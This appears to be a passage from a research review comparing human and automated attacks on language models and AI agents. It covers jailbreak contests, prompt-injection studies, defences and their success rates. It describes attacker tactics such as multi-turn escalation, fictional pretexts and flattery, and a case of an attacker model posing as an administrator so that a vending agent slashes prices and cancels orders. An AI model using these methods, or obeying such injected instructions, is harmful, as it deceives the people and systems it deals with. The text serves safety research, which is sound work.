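Most of Inie's non-professional participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. These are enthusiasts' recollections of attacking early models. The professional testers Davies described have since needed several hours for the most closely guarded material, so an afternoon may no longer be enough for the hardest targets.

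Contests and crowdwork give more reliable numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which players attacked AI agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, such as shops and clinics. Players tried to make the agents break their rules by talking to them directly or by planting instructions in material the agents read. The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes.

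| Study | People | Attempts | Average attempts per person | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 conversations | 120 | About 35%, by the workers' own ratings |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 messages | 128 | About 2% |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | About 3.4% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | About 3.2% |

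The averages overstate how long an ordinary person keeps trying. On Crucible, the average was 128 attempts and the median was only 18. The median is a better measure of ordinary persistence, but what a model has to withstand depends on the most persistent users.

The success rates in the table also count different things. In Ganguli's study, an attempt was a whole conversation, and after every message the worker saw two answers and could pick the more harmful one. In a four-turn conversation, the worker therefore saw eight answers, any of which could be harmful. Zou and colleagues themselves mainly report the share of user sessions that succeeded, which averaged 12.7%. If that figure covers the same attempts as the table, players made three or four attempts in a typical session.

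Attackers' own judgements of success are not very reliable either. Ganguli and colleagues asked three other people to rate how successful the attack had been in each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among these raters and the original attacker was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. An attacker who cannot reliably recognise success will sometimes stop too early or continue after succeeding.

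In the more recent contest, players could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about one attempt in four, and only 13% of the submissions succeeded. The players may have had little to lose by submitting a doubtful attack. An attack also had to conceal the agent's action from its user, and a model scored the concealment, so players could have triggered the right action and still failed.

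Organisers influence persistence through payment and rules. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some used a template for insults and changed only the target and the first letter. In Zou's contest, players could win prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and let other players "steal" the prize with a shorter one.

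The design of a game may also affect how long people persist. HackAPrompt had ten levels, each with its own constraints, and players who finished one could see that there was another. A million or more people have played the game behind *Gandalf the Red*, but that figure doesn't show how long they kept playing.

People have put much more time into attacking some protected systems. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's input and output, reports thousands of hours of red-teaming. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites that paper as an example of a defence that people or adaptive attacks still get past. But total hours are hard to compare with the numbers in the table, because a thousand people working an hour each may learn much less than ten people working a hundred hours each.

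### A few people do most of the work

In Ganguli's study, about 50 of the 324 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 conversations each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The researchers also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful answers, and found that some were particularly effective. They treated effectiveness and output as separate influences on their results, since someone who does a lot of attacks may simply want the money.

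Despite all this effort, the crowdworkers missed one of the simplest attacks, which is to ask the model to play a malevolent character. The researchers found that this produced harmful answers when they tried out the models themselves, and they list it among the successful types of attack absent from the crowdworkers' 38,961 conversations. Within months of ChatGPT's release, hobbyists were using such characters all the time. The workers had chosen a topic for each conversation and had little reason to look for a method that would work on every topic, so their persistence produced many examples of the methods they already had.

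The organisers of the later contest also say that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They looked for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only minor changes, and found five families. One player contributed all the attacks in the largest family, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The next three families also came from one player each, and nine players contributed to the fifth.

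These players had found something they could reuse, rather than succeeding repeatedly by luck. The four families that each came from a single player contain only 98 of the 8,648 successful attacks, so most successful attacks were more specific or less similar to one another. The result fits the craft view better than the community view, because four people seem to have found something broadly useful that the others lacked. But the organisers caution that players may have started from techniques they already knew.

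### Repetition and learning

Suppose jailbreak attempts against a model succeed 0.4% of the time, slightly less than the 0.5% that players achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in that contest. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.996^n, which is about 18% for 50 attempts and 86.5% for 500. The chance would be about 7% for someone who stopped after 18 attempts, like the median Crucible user, and about 90% for someone who made the contest's average of 585 attempts, all on this one model.

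This calculation implies that a very low success rate protects a model from casual attackers but hardly at all from persistent ones, and that persistence matters more than talent. Tripling the number of attempts would help about as much as tripling one's skill at writing them, and a program can triple its attempts much more easily than a person can.

Players in the contest made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios (80%), but they did so in 13. Players did not divide their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but this calculation still seems to have overestimated how much repetition would help.

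One likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder than others. As an extreme example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 4% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall success rate is again 0.4%. After 50 attempts at every scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak 4%, and another 450 attempts at each will achieve practically nothing because the remaining scenarios can't be broken.

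Another likely reason is that players reused what worked. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a player who had succeeded in one scenario could submit slightly different versions of the same attack and succeed again, which raised the success rate without adding any new scenarios.

Learning can also make the formula underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 0.4% chance on each of the first 50 attempts, then works out what triggers the refusals and has a 2% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of succeeding at least once in the 100 attempts is about 70%. The formula gives 33% because it assumes the chance stays at 0.4% throughout.

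Zou and colleagues saw a possible sign of such learning. They added OpenAI's o3 model late in their contest, and warn that the late addition may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, players had practised on other models for weeks and presumably had attacks ready.

In the more recent contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same as attempts added up. Most players may not have improved much, or they may have improved but moved on to harder scenarios. The published totals combine everyone's attempts, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

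For several models, however, the success rate rose suddenly. The organisers link the sharpest rises, against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, to the discovery of attacks that worked in many scenarios. This suggests much of the learning came from occasional discoveries separated by long stretches of failure.

Players seem to have needed to discover more than the right general strategy. The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies. Attempts using the most successful strategy worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, so telling a beginner to use it would not have helped much. The players who did well must have known something about how or where to apply it.

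The target also affected how much players could learn from a success. The organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on every other model, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Players who practised on easy targets got encouragement quickly but learned little that would help them with hard ones. Those who persisted with a hard target failed far more often, but their rare successes were much more useful against other models.

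Once someone has found a working attack, other people need much less persistence. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks from their contest and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios, including models that had not been in the contest. Players had needed about 1.8 million attempts to produce the collection, so these results do not show that a person without these attacks could break an AI agent in ten attempts.

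None of this shows that people get better with practice, because the published results do not track individuals over time. Repeated contests could provide that evidence. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, the organisers held the more recent contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. If some people played in several rounds, the organisers could check whether they needed fewer attempts each time, and whether they improved faster than newcomers who had only read about the earlier attacks.

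## Direct contests between people and automated attacks

A fair comparison between people and programs must give both the same targets. In the two most detailed comparisons, from 2024 and 2025, people broke more targets than the programs did. But neither comparison gave the two sides equal resources, which may explain some of the human lead.

### The Scale AI study

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming and benefits if human red-teaming looks worth paying for.

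Nearly all of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six of them attacked each defence. They used a chat window and could choose between three levels of randomness, but couldn't see anything inside the model.

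They tried to get answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of an answer, a second person tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried. GPT-4o also had to judge the answer harmful, and it rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that human reviewers had approved.

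The four defences were all built on small Llama 3 models:

- RR disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, which tends to turn the answer into gibberish.
- LAT trains the model to refuse even while the training process is disturbing its internal activity.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.
- CYGNET, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI, has a "circuit breaker" that detects harmful content and, in the company's chat interface, ends the conversation.

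Two of the automated attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, used gradients. The other four needed only the target's replies. PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, is probably the closest to how a person works.

| Share of requests broken (%) | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
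| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| ZeroShot | 1.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 | not reported |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | not reported |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 34.2 | not reported |
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 |

The combined row counts a request as broken if any automated attack broke it. People's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defences that Li and colleagues tested against both. They didn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET. The zeros reported for it come from its developers' paper, which may have used different instructions for the model, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

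The automated results would also have been a poor guide to choosing a defence, because CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but was weaker against people. Some kinds of request, including harassment and bullying, were harder for automated attacks than for people.

In a separate experiment, the red-teamers attacked a model that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology. They had no technical background in the subject and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it and let them choose their questions. After 240 hours of work on 43 questions, the red-teamers had recovered answers to more of them than the six programs combined, by 25.6 percentage points. The programs kept their default settings throughout and got no extra time.

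### How the defences felt to attack

Li and colleagues also published the red-teamers' answers to an optional survey about each defence. The answers are short, but they help explain what people did that the automated attacks did not.

Particular words made RR produce gibberish, and it rarely recovered, so people had to return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. They learned to work slowly, avoid blunt requests, and identify the words that triggered gibberish so they could rephrase them. One person said the model was more or less "cheating", because it made normal conversation impossible. Another noticed that even a harmless question about what doctors do could trigger gibberish.

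People generally found DERTA easier to jailbreak. It often started helping again after a refusal, although one person had to keep repeating that the request was part of a game. One recommended asking directly before trying anything more complicated.

LAT cut off its answers partway through and, after refusing a harmful request, sometimes refused harmless questions too. To get past this, one person asked about unrelated subjects, such as sheep in New Zealand, before trying again, but didn't know whether it helped.

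One red-teamer compared attacking CYGNET to making lemonade: "You have to squeeze a lot of lemons to get what you want". Another said direct requests worked extremely well on it. Red-teamers also disagreed about how well fiction worked against DERTA. They were all experienced professionals attacking the same models, so either their skills differed a lot or some of their conclusions came from luck.

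The red-teamers may also have misjudged how difficult the attacks were. One thought that successes against CYGNET took an extra 10 to 15 minutes on average, apparently compared with DERTA. Across all the red-teamers, the difference was only about four minutes, with successful attacks averaging 16.5 minutes on CYGNET and 12.6 on DERTA. That person may have been slower than the others, or may have remembered the difference as larger than it was. RR resisted people most often, yet its average was only 13.9 minutes, because the averages leave out failed attempts.

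The survey's best evidence of skill is that people changed their approach to suit the defence. One person had relied heavily on fiction that reverses the model's usual rules, found LAT almost immune to it, and switched to a method based on tone. The automated attacks had no equivalent way to learn from one defence and change their approach on the next.

Several people thought the defences had made the models worse to use, and one said they would avoid all of them as a user.

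### What the extra turns were worth

Only the red-teamers could hold a conversation with the target. PAIR could revise its prompt based on the target's reply, but each new prompt started a new conversation. The automated attacks therefore couldn't build up to the harmful request through a series of innocent ones, which was one of the tactics that worked against all four defences.

Among people's successful attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn. If the single-turn successes had been spread evenly across the defences, counting only those would cut the human success rate on LAT from 75% to about 6%, which is less than the six programs achieved together. This calculation is unfair to people, who had no reason to finish in one message and would presumably have tried harder to do so if the rules had required it. But it shows that the use of multiple turns could account for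 much of the gap between people and programs. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to a single turn in a future study, which would help separate the effect of turns from that of skill.

They could also have given the programs more turns. An automated multi-turn method called Crescendo already existed, but they left it out because its developers had not released the code. More recent results suggest that extra turns might have raised the programs' success rate. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports results for attacker models trained with reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the target. The smaller attacker succeeded on 69.5% of HarmBench requests in single-turn mode and 84.5% in multi-turn mode. A larger one succeeded on 79.5% and 91.0%.

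Extra turns did not help a weaker attacker in the same study, a small model that the researchers had altered to stop refusing but had not trained to attack. It succeeded on 14.0% of requests in single-turn mode and 13.5% in multi-turn mode. An attacker has to know how to use a longer conversation, so even if turns explain most of the gap in the Scale AI study, the red-teamers' skill may still have mattered.

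People also had a time limit but could send as many messages as they liked within it, while the programs had a fixed number of steps. Human red-teaming was orders of magnitude more expensive, so equal spending might have produced a different result. Li and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that the study doesn't show that human red-teaming is superior. It does show that a low success rate for standard automated attacks doesn't prove that people will fail too.

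A stronger program later matched people's success against at least one of these defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked RR, which they call Circuit Breakers, with a reinforcement-learning program and report a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The program ran 32 sessions of five tries for each request. Its score included the target's probability of producing the forbidden text, which people using a chat window cannot see. No people attacked RR in that study, and the program had a much larger budget than the ones in the Scale AI study. Even so, the earlier 8.3% reflected the limits of the six attacks at least as much as the strength of the defence.

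### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr and colleagues ran their own comparison between people and a program, using prompt injection. They took their tasks from AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does office work with simulated tools such as email and Slack. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The contest included ten models and five defences. Some repeated or emphasised the user's instructions, some used a separate detector for injected text, and one, called MELON, ran the model a second time to check for suspicious actions. Players could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names behind pseudonyms and didn't tell players that defences might be in place.

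The researchers could compare people with their search program on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and usually a defence. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded on 20 of the 29 (69%) within 800 queries per scenario.

This is good evidence that all 29 systems were vulnerable, and a developer who had relied on this program alone would have missed nine of them. The result is much weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, because the 100% combines the successes of everyone who took part. Up to about 500 people attacked each scenario independently, while the program had one run.

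A fairer comparison is with individuals, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. Each scenario is worth about 3.4 percentage points, so the best person was ahead of the program by only one or two scenarios. This comparison also favors the human side, because it uses the best of three people, chosen after seeing the results, but not the best of three runs of the program.

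More runs would probably have helped the program a lot. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied greatly between runs and that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Most of its 800 queries therefore added little, and starting again might have been more useful than continuing. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, the repetition formula implies that three runs would break 97% of them. The real figure would be lower because the scenarios varied in difficulty. The comparison doesn't show how much of the human lead would remain after a few restarts.

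The researchers also found that people needed fewer queries than the program, and that the best participant used as few as 50. But they appear to have counted each person's queries separately. If 300 people make 50 attempts each, they make 15,000 in total, far more than the program's 800. So the group may look efficient only because its members work at the same time.

### Rules that held people back

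The contest's scoring rules also put people at a disadvantage. To score, they had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the program only had to complete the attacker's. The paper's figures count only the attacker's task for both sides, but the players were still trying to complete both.

The scoring and prizes also rewarded short prompts. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read), so players gained more from breaking a new scenario than from shortening an old attack. But players who shortened their attacks to win one of the $200 prizes had less time for the scenarios they hadn't broken. The researchers say that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and that the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each.

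Players also had less information about the defences than the program did. When the program attacked a detector, it received the detector's verdict and level of confidence, which players couldn't see, so it could tell whether a new version was getting closer to passing. In a separate test on Llama 3.3 70B, giving the program a description of the MELON defence raised its success rate from 76% to 95%. Skilled people might have benefited from the same information, and the researchers recommend giving it to human red-teamers in future.

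The per-attempt success rates are almost no use for comparing people with automated attacks, because beginners and repeated submissions affect them so much. On one task, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with a defence (43.7%) than without one (28.8%). Players may have solved one version first and then submitted the same attack to the other. The defence itself probably didn't make the model weaker.

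On another task, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0% in all four conditions, although the researchers say that players defeated every challenge. A single success in several thousand attempts would round down to 0.0%, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

People do not always do well against defences either. *CommandSans* (2025) reports a test of a defence that removes injected instructions from the material an agent reads. Human experts succeeded in 34.4% of cases without the defence and 2.8% with it, and found only two distinct strategies that worked. The developers ran the test themselves and did not include an automated attacker. The result is consistent with Nasr and colleagues, because the experts still broke the defence in some cases.

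### Comparisons on recent models

The more recent comparisons also concern prompt injection. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in a picture. They hired seven expert red-teamers, who spent 144 hours in total attacking it. This cost about $20,000, the same as the prize money in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

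The experts attacked AI agents doing simulated banking tasks, using 42 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. They could see the agent's replies and actions. They wrote 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model. The researchers also ran two automated attackers. One used reinforcement learning to write a short ending for a fixed prompt, with 200 tries for each combination of model, task and goal. The other was an agent that wrote, tested and revised whole prompts.

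The researchers then pooled all the attacks and tried them on every model. The table gives the share of pairings that at least one attack broke, with the untrusted material supplied as ordinary text or a picture.

| Model | Text, people only (%) | Text, people and programs (%) | Picture, people only (%) | Picture, people and programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
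| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6 | 83.3 | 21.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

On GPT-5.4 mini, the seven experts broke 20 of the 42 pairings with ordinary text, and adding the automated attacks brought the total to about 35. (The paper says the pooled figures cover 45 pairings, but for these four models they only correspond to whole numbers if the total is 42.) The programs found many successful attacks that the experts had missed, the reverse of what happened on the 29 scenarios.

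The other rows are weaker evidence about programs than they seem. People had already broken nearly every pairing on Claude Haiku 4.5, which left almost none for the programs to add. That success rate also depended on an instruction telling the agent to act without asking for clarification. With the normal instructions, none of the attacks the researchers report trying on Haiku had worked.

The automated attackers added nothing on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the researchers only tried automated attacks developed against weaker models. The people had worked on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 directly, so this doesn't show that people are better at attacking stronger models. The paper also doesn't report how the programs did on the same 42 pairings without the human attacks, which would be the most direct comparison.

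Small groups of people no longer break everything they attack. Seven experts failed on more than four-fifths of the pairings for the two strongest models, even without the picture defence. Hundreds of contest players might have found more jailbreaks, since they would have made many more independent starts.

Automated attackers did better in OpenAI's comparison. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the large public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, so they could compare their attackers with the human contestants. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained specifically for this work, succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the contestants.

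In this comparison, the automated attacker had more resources than the people. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. During training, GPT-Red often saw how likely the target had been to produce each token, and it received feedback from other models that judged its attacks. The contest players saw only the agent's response. Many of them were also beginners, so matching the human red-teamers as a group may be much easier than matching the best of them. The comparison also comes from OpenAI, which built GPT-Red and uses it to train its own models.

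On prompt injection, people's 2025 lead over automated attackers has shrunk and may have reversed for a developer that can afford to train an attacker on this scale. The trend for jailbreaks is less clear. The best attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* got GPT-4.1 to comply with 91% of HarmBench requests, a slightly higher success rate than Scale AI's red-teamers achieved against any of the four defences they faced. But GPT-4.1 did not have those defences, and no people attacked it under the same conditions.

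## Which human behaviours attacker models reproduce

A program can break as many targets as people do while using different methods. Gradient attacks, for example, find strings of text that no person would think of typing. Attacker models are closer to people, because they write ordinary sentences and can read the target's answers. But imitating a human behaviour may not make a model succeed more often. A model may also use a strategy it has read about or its operator suggested without being able to invent one.

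### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026; first circulated in 2025) gives the most detailed account of how attacker models behave in conversation. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The targets were nine widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and couldn't see the attackers' reasoning. Each attacker had ten turns to get each target to fulfil each of 70 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons. Nobody intervened once a conversation had started.

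Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a success. For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one attacker got a reply scoring 5 from at least one target.

This figure pools many attempts, since each request had 36 conversations and 360 replies in which to succeed. Individual replies rarely scored 5, and the share that did ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. Results also varied widely by target. The four attackers together succeeded on 63 requests against DeepSeek-V3, 43 against GPT-4o and two against Claude 4 Sonnet.

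| Attacker | Requests that succeeded with at least one target (of 70) | Average score per reply | Refusals from targets | Behaviour after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 1.85 | 1,236 | Usually stopped, or summarised the answers |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 2.19 | 1,014 | Kept asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 1.70 | 801 | Often thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 0.55 | 2,003 | Seldom succeeded |

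Qwen3 235B often told the target which tactics it planned to use, although it was instructed not to. Sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave three top-scoring answers, the most of any target. The comparison with the attackers is uneven because, for each request, a target gave one reply when asked directly and 40 to the four attackers combined. But the average score per reply, which extra attempts don't inflate, also rose, from at most 0.56 for direct requests to at least 1.70 for the three stronger attackers.

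The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker on some of the requests. Only four of 900 replies scored 5, so they concluded that reasoning was essential. Reasoning doesn't seem to be enough, though, because Qwen3 235B also reasons and had a lower average score as an attacker than DeepSeek-V3 (0.89).

The attackers were also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. The researchers told them that the attack would take several turns and explained how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. They had refined these instructions through extensive testing. The attackers didn't appear able to succeed when given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target.

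### The attacker's general ability

A model may attack badly because it is reluctant or because it lacks the ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed most of the reluctance by training 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using four published attack methods. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

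They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. What mattered most was the gap between the two. The researchers defined it as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The researchers fitted a line to each target's results. The median line was

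logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

According to this line, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam, like the strongest in the study, would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, about 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 7% against one that scores 82%.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can protect a fairly weak model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training could also make a model a much better attacker than its exam score predicts. GPT-Red seems to be an example, since OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and it outperforms GPT-5.5 at prompt injection.

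Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast that people will become less effective at jailbreaking as models improve. They assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and would attack as well as a language model with that score. No people attacked models in the study, and an exam score may be a poor measure of jailbreaking skill. The forecast also treats a person's ability as fixed, though people learn from one another and can use software. The forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than the results for models.

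### Interpreting a reply

When a model refuses, human jailbreakers try to work out why. Attacker models can also use replies to improve an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker did better by repeatedly revising one attack than by making the same number of separate attempts.

In another reported example, GPT-Red had to find a secret four-digit number. It used the target's answers to narrow down the possibilities until one was left. If each answer had halved the remaining possibilities, 14 answers would have been enough to identify one number out of 10,000. Each question depended on the previous answers, so the attacker was not just rewording the same request.

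Better feedback doesn't always help an attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the model that graded the target's replies. A better grader picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, but the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed hardly changed. Both attackers tested were small models, which may not have been able to use better feedback.

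None of these tests shows whether models interpret a refusal as well as people do. GPT-Red also got more feedback than people do. A fair test would give people and models the same failed conversation and compare their next messages.

### Adopting a persona

Attacker models readily pretend to be someone else. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an Andon Labs AI agent that chatted with customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It added false details that made its message look like it came from a trusted administrator. This got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

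This was a real product that GPT-Red hadn't attacked during training, so its success is more impressive than another benchmark result. But Wallace and colleagues don't say how often the attack would have worked without the false identity, and the practice runs may have mattered as much.

Pretexts were also common in Hagendorff and colleagues' transcripts. About 69% of the attackers' messages presented the request as education or research, and 66% used a hypothetical situation. Flattery or attempts to build rapport appeared in 85%. Two research assistants drew up most of the categories from a sample of conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the attackers, then did most of the labelling.

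These percentages show that models can copy how people persuade, but not whether the persuasion worked. Nobody removed the flattery and reran the conversations to find out, as Yu and colleagues did with the parts of a persona prompt. An attacker model may flatter the target in most messages only because its instructions suggest it.

There is some indirect evidence that social skill helps attacker models. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering, and they suspect that psychological insight and persuasiveness matter. But models that are good at one subject are usually good at the others, and a model can do well on a psychology exam without being persuasive.

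### Escalating over several turns

*FERRET* (2026) describes most earlier work on attacker models as single-turn, which rules out escalation. It presents a system that holds longer conversations and gradually improves its opening messages.

The attacker models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study escalated gradually, from a greeting to harmless questions to larger requests. All but Grok 3 Mini got their highest-scoring answers before the tenth turn, and allowing longer conversations didn't improve the success rate. The researchers didn't test the same attackers with only one message, so it is unclear how much the extra turns contributed.

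Panfilov and colleagues compared Crescendo, the multi-turn method missing from the Scale AI study, with two single-turn methods, PAIR and TAP. With the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall but better on the more robust targets. They attribute Crescendo's earlier success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker, which was more capable than most of the models in their study.

This fits the results in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where extra turns helped trained attackers but not an untrained one. A model can easily follow a plan to escalate, but judging how far to go in the next message is harder and seems to require more ability or training. Even GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks than on other kinds, and Wallace and colleagues list this as future work.

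### Abandoning a failed approach

*AutoRedTeamer* describes an attacker program that picks from a library of attacks and can apply several to the same request. It rarely uses the same attack twice in a row. If a prompt keeps failing, the program can write a replacement based on prompts that worked.

Switching attacks helps only if the next one is better. When the program chose its attacks at random, it succeeded on 12% of requests to GPT-4o. When a language model chose them without any record of past results, it succeeded on 43%. Both versions could switch after a failed attack, so the difference came mainly from choosing more suitable attacks.

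GPT-Red could also abandon whole tasks. In one test, GPT-Red and plain GPT-5.5 each had ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, and could choose which to attack next. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. These results, from three runs of each model, suggest that training improved how GPT-Red handled difficult tasks, though the improvement may have come from writing better attacks rather than from deciding better when to move on.

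In early GPT-Red experiments with a single target, attackers often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training against many targets encouraged them to look for each one's particular weaknesses. When the researchers tried attacks designed for one target on eight others, many failed, as they would expect if the attacker had tailored them to the original target.

The Scale AI red-teamer who gave up on fiction changed approach after far fewer attempts than GPT-Red, which learned to vary its approach over an enormous number of training attempts.

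Some defences leave an attacker model few ways to succeed. Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to every message, telling the target to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had been harmful. DeepSeek-R1, the attacker, received the refusals and had several turns to change its approach, but only five of its 900 messages got a top-scoring answer.

### Remembering what worked

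A program can keep much better records than the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed. AutoRedTeamer stores past requests, the attacks it used on them, and each attack's success rate and cost. When it gets a new request, it looks up similar ones and checks which combinations of attacks worked.

With this memory, the program succeeded on 69% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, compared with 43% without it, and needed 16 queries instead of 24. This is the clearest evidence that a human-like behaviour helps an automated attacker, because the researchers removed the memory and measured the effect, but they report it for only one target.

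Memory doesn't guarantee that an attacker will beat its competitors. AutoDAN-Turbo, another program that collects strategies as it goes, beat AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, succeeding on 76% of requests, and tied with it on Mixtral 8x7B. These results come from AutoRedTeamer's developers, but they claim that it had a higher success rate than other methods on all four models they tested. AutoRedTeamer did, however, use far fewer queries to build its collection of strategies.

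Most of the attack programs that researchers compare with people keep no record of what worked on earlier requests. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, ran every attack separately for each request, so a program couldn't reuse a successful approach on the next one. They point out that people do apply their discoveries to new requests, as the best contest players did when they reused an attack in many scenarios. Comparisons with these programs therefore underestimate what automation can do.

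### Borrowing from others

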